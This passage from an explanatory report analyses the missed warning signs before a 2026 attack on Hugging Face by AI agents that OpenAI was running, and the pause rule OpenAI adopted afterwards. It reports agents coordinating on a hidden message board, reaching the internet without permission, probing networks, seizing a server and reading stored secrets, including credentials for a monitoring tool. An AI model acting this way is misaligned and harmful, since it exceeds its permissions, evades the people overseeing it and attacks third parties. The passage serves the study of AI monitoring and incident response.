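| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | Response | Days before the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
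| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The tests continued | 46 |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test | 14 |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal server | Staff rebuilt the server, and tests resumed on 7 July | 6 |

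OpenAI knew that the activity came from AIs, so establishing this, which would be the hardest step with Northmere, took almost no time. Staff had also linked the June alert to the message board, but they did not recognise how serious it was. Even in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. Much as in the Crypto AG case, one part of the organisation had information that did not reach the people who could have used it.

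The amount of activity did not prompt a response either. METR and Redwood Research identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on the board, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. A slow response also gives an AI time to interfere with its investigators. By the time OpenAI intervened, its agents had been able to read 956 stored secrets. Axios reports that these included credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool.

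The warnings look clearer in hindsight. A company running huge numbers of agents probably receives many alerts about harmless faults, and an agent that probes a network during a hacking test is doing something close to its assigned task. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner, and says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company made this assessment knowing what to look for.

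OpenAI has since changed what happens when staff are unsure. In June, the test could continue unless somebody saw a good reason to stop it. Now, if staff receive one of the most serious alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

Such a rule would be much harder to apply to firms. Pausing a test delays OpenAI's work, but freezing Northmere's accounts could leave eleven people without wages and its customers without electricity contracts. In the earlier base-rate example, a single test wrongly flagged 99,999 firms, and no government could freeze all their accounts while it checked. Authorities could more easily take small, reversible steps, such as delaying an unusually large payment until someone had met the investor. Such a delay would give investigators more time only if the AI needed that payment to reach its goal.
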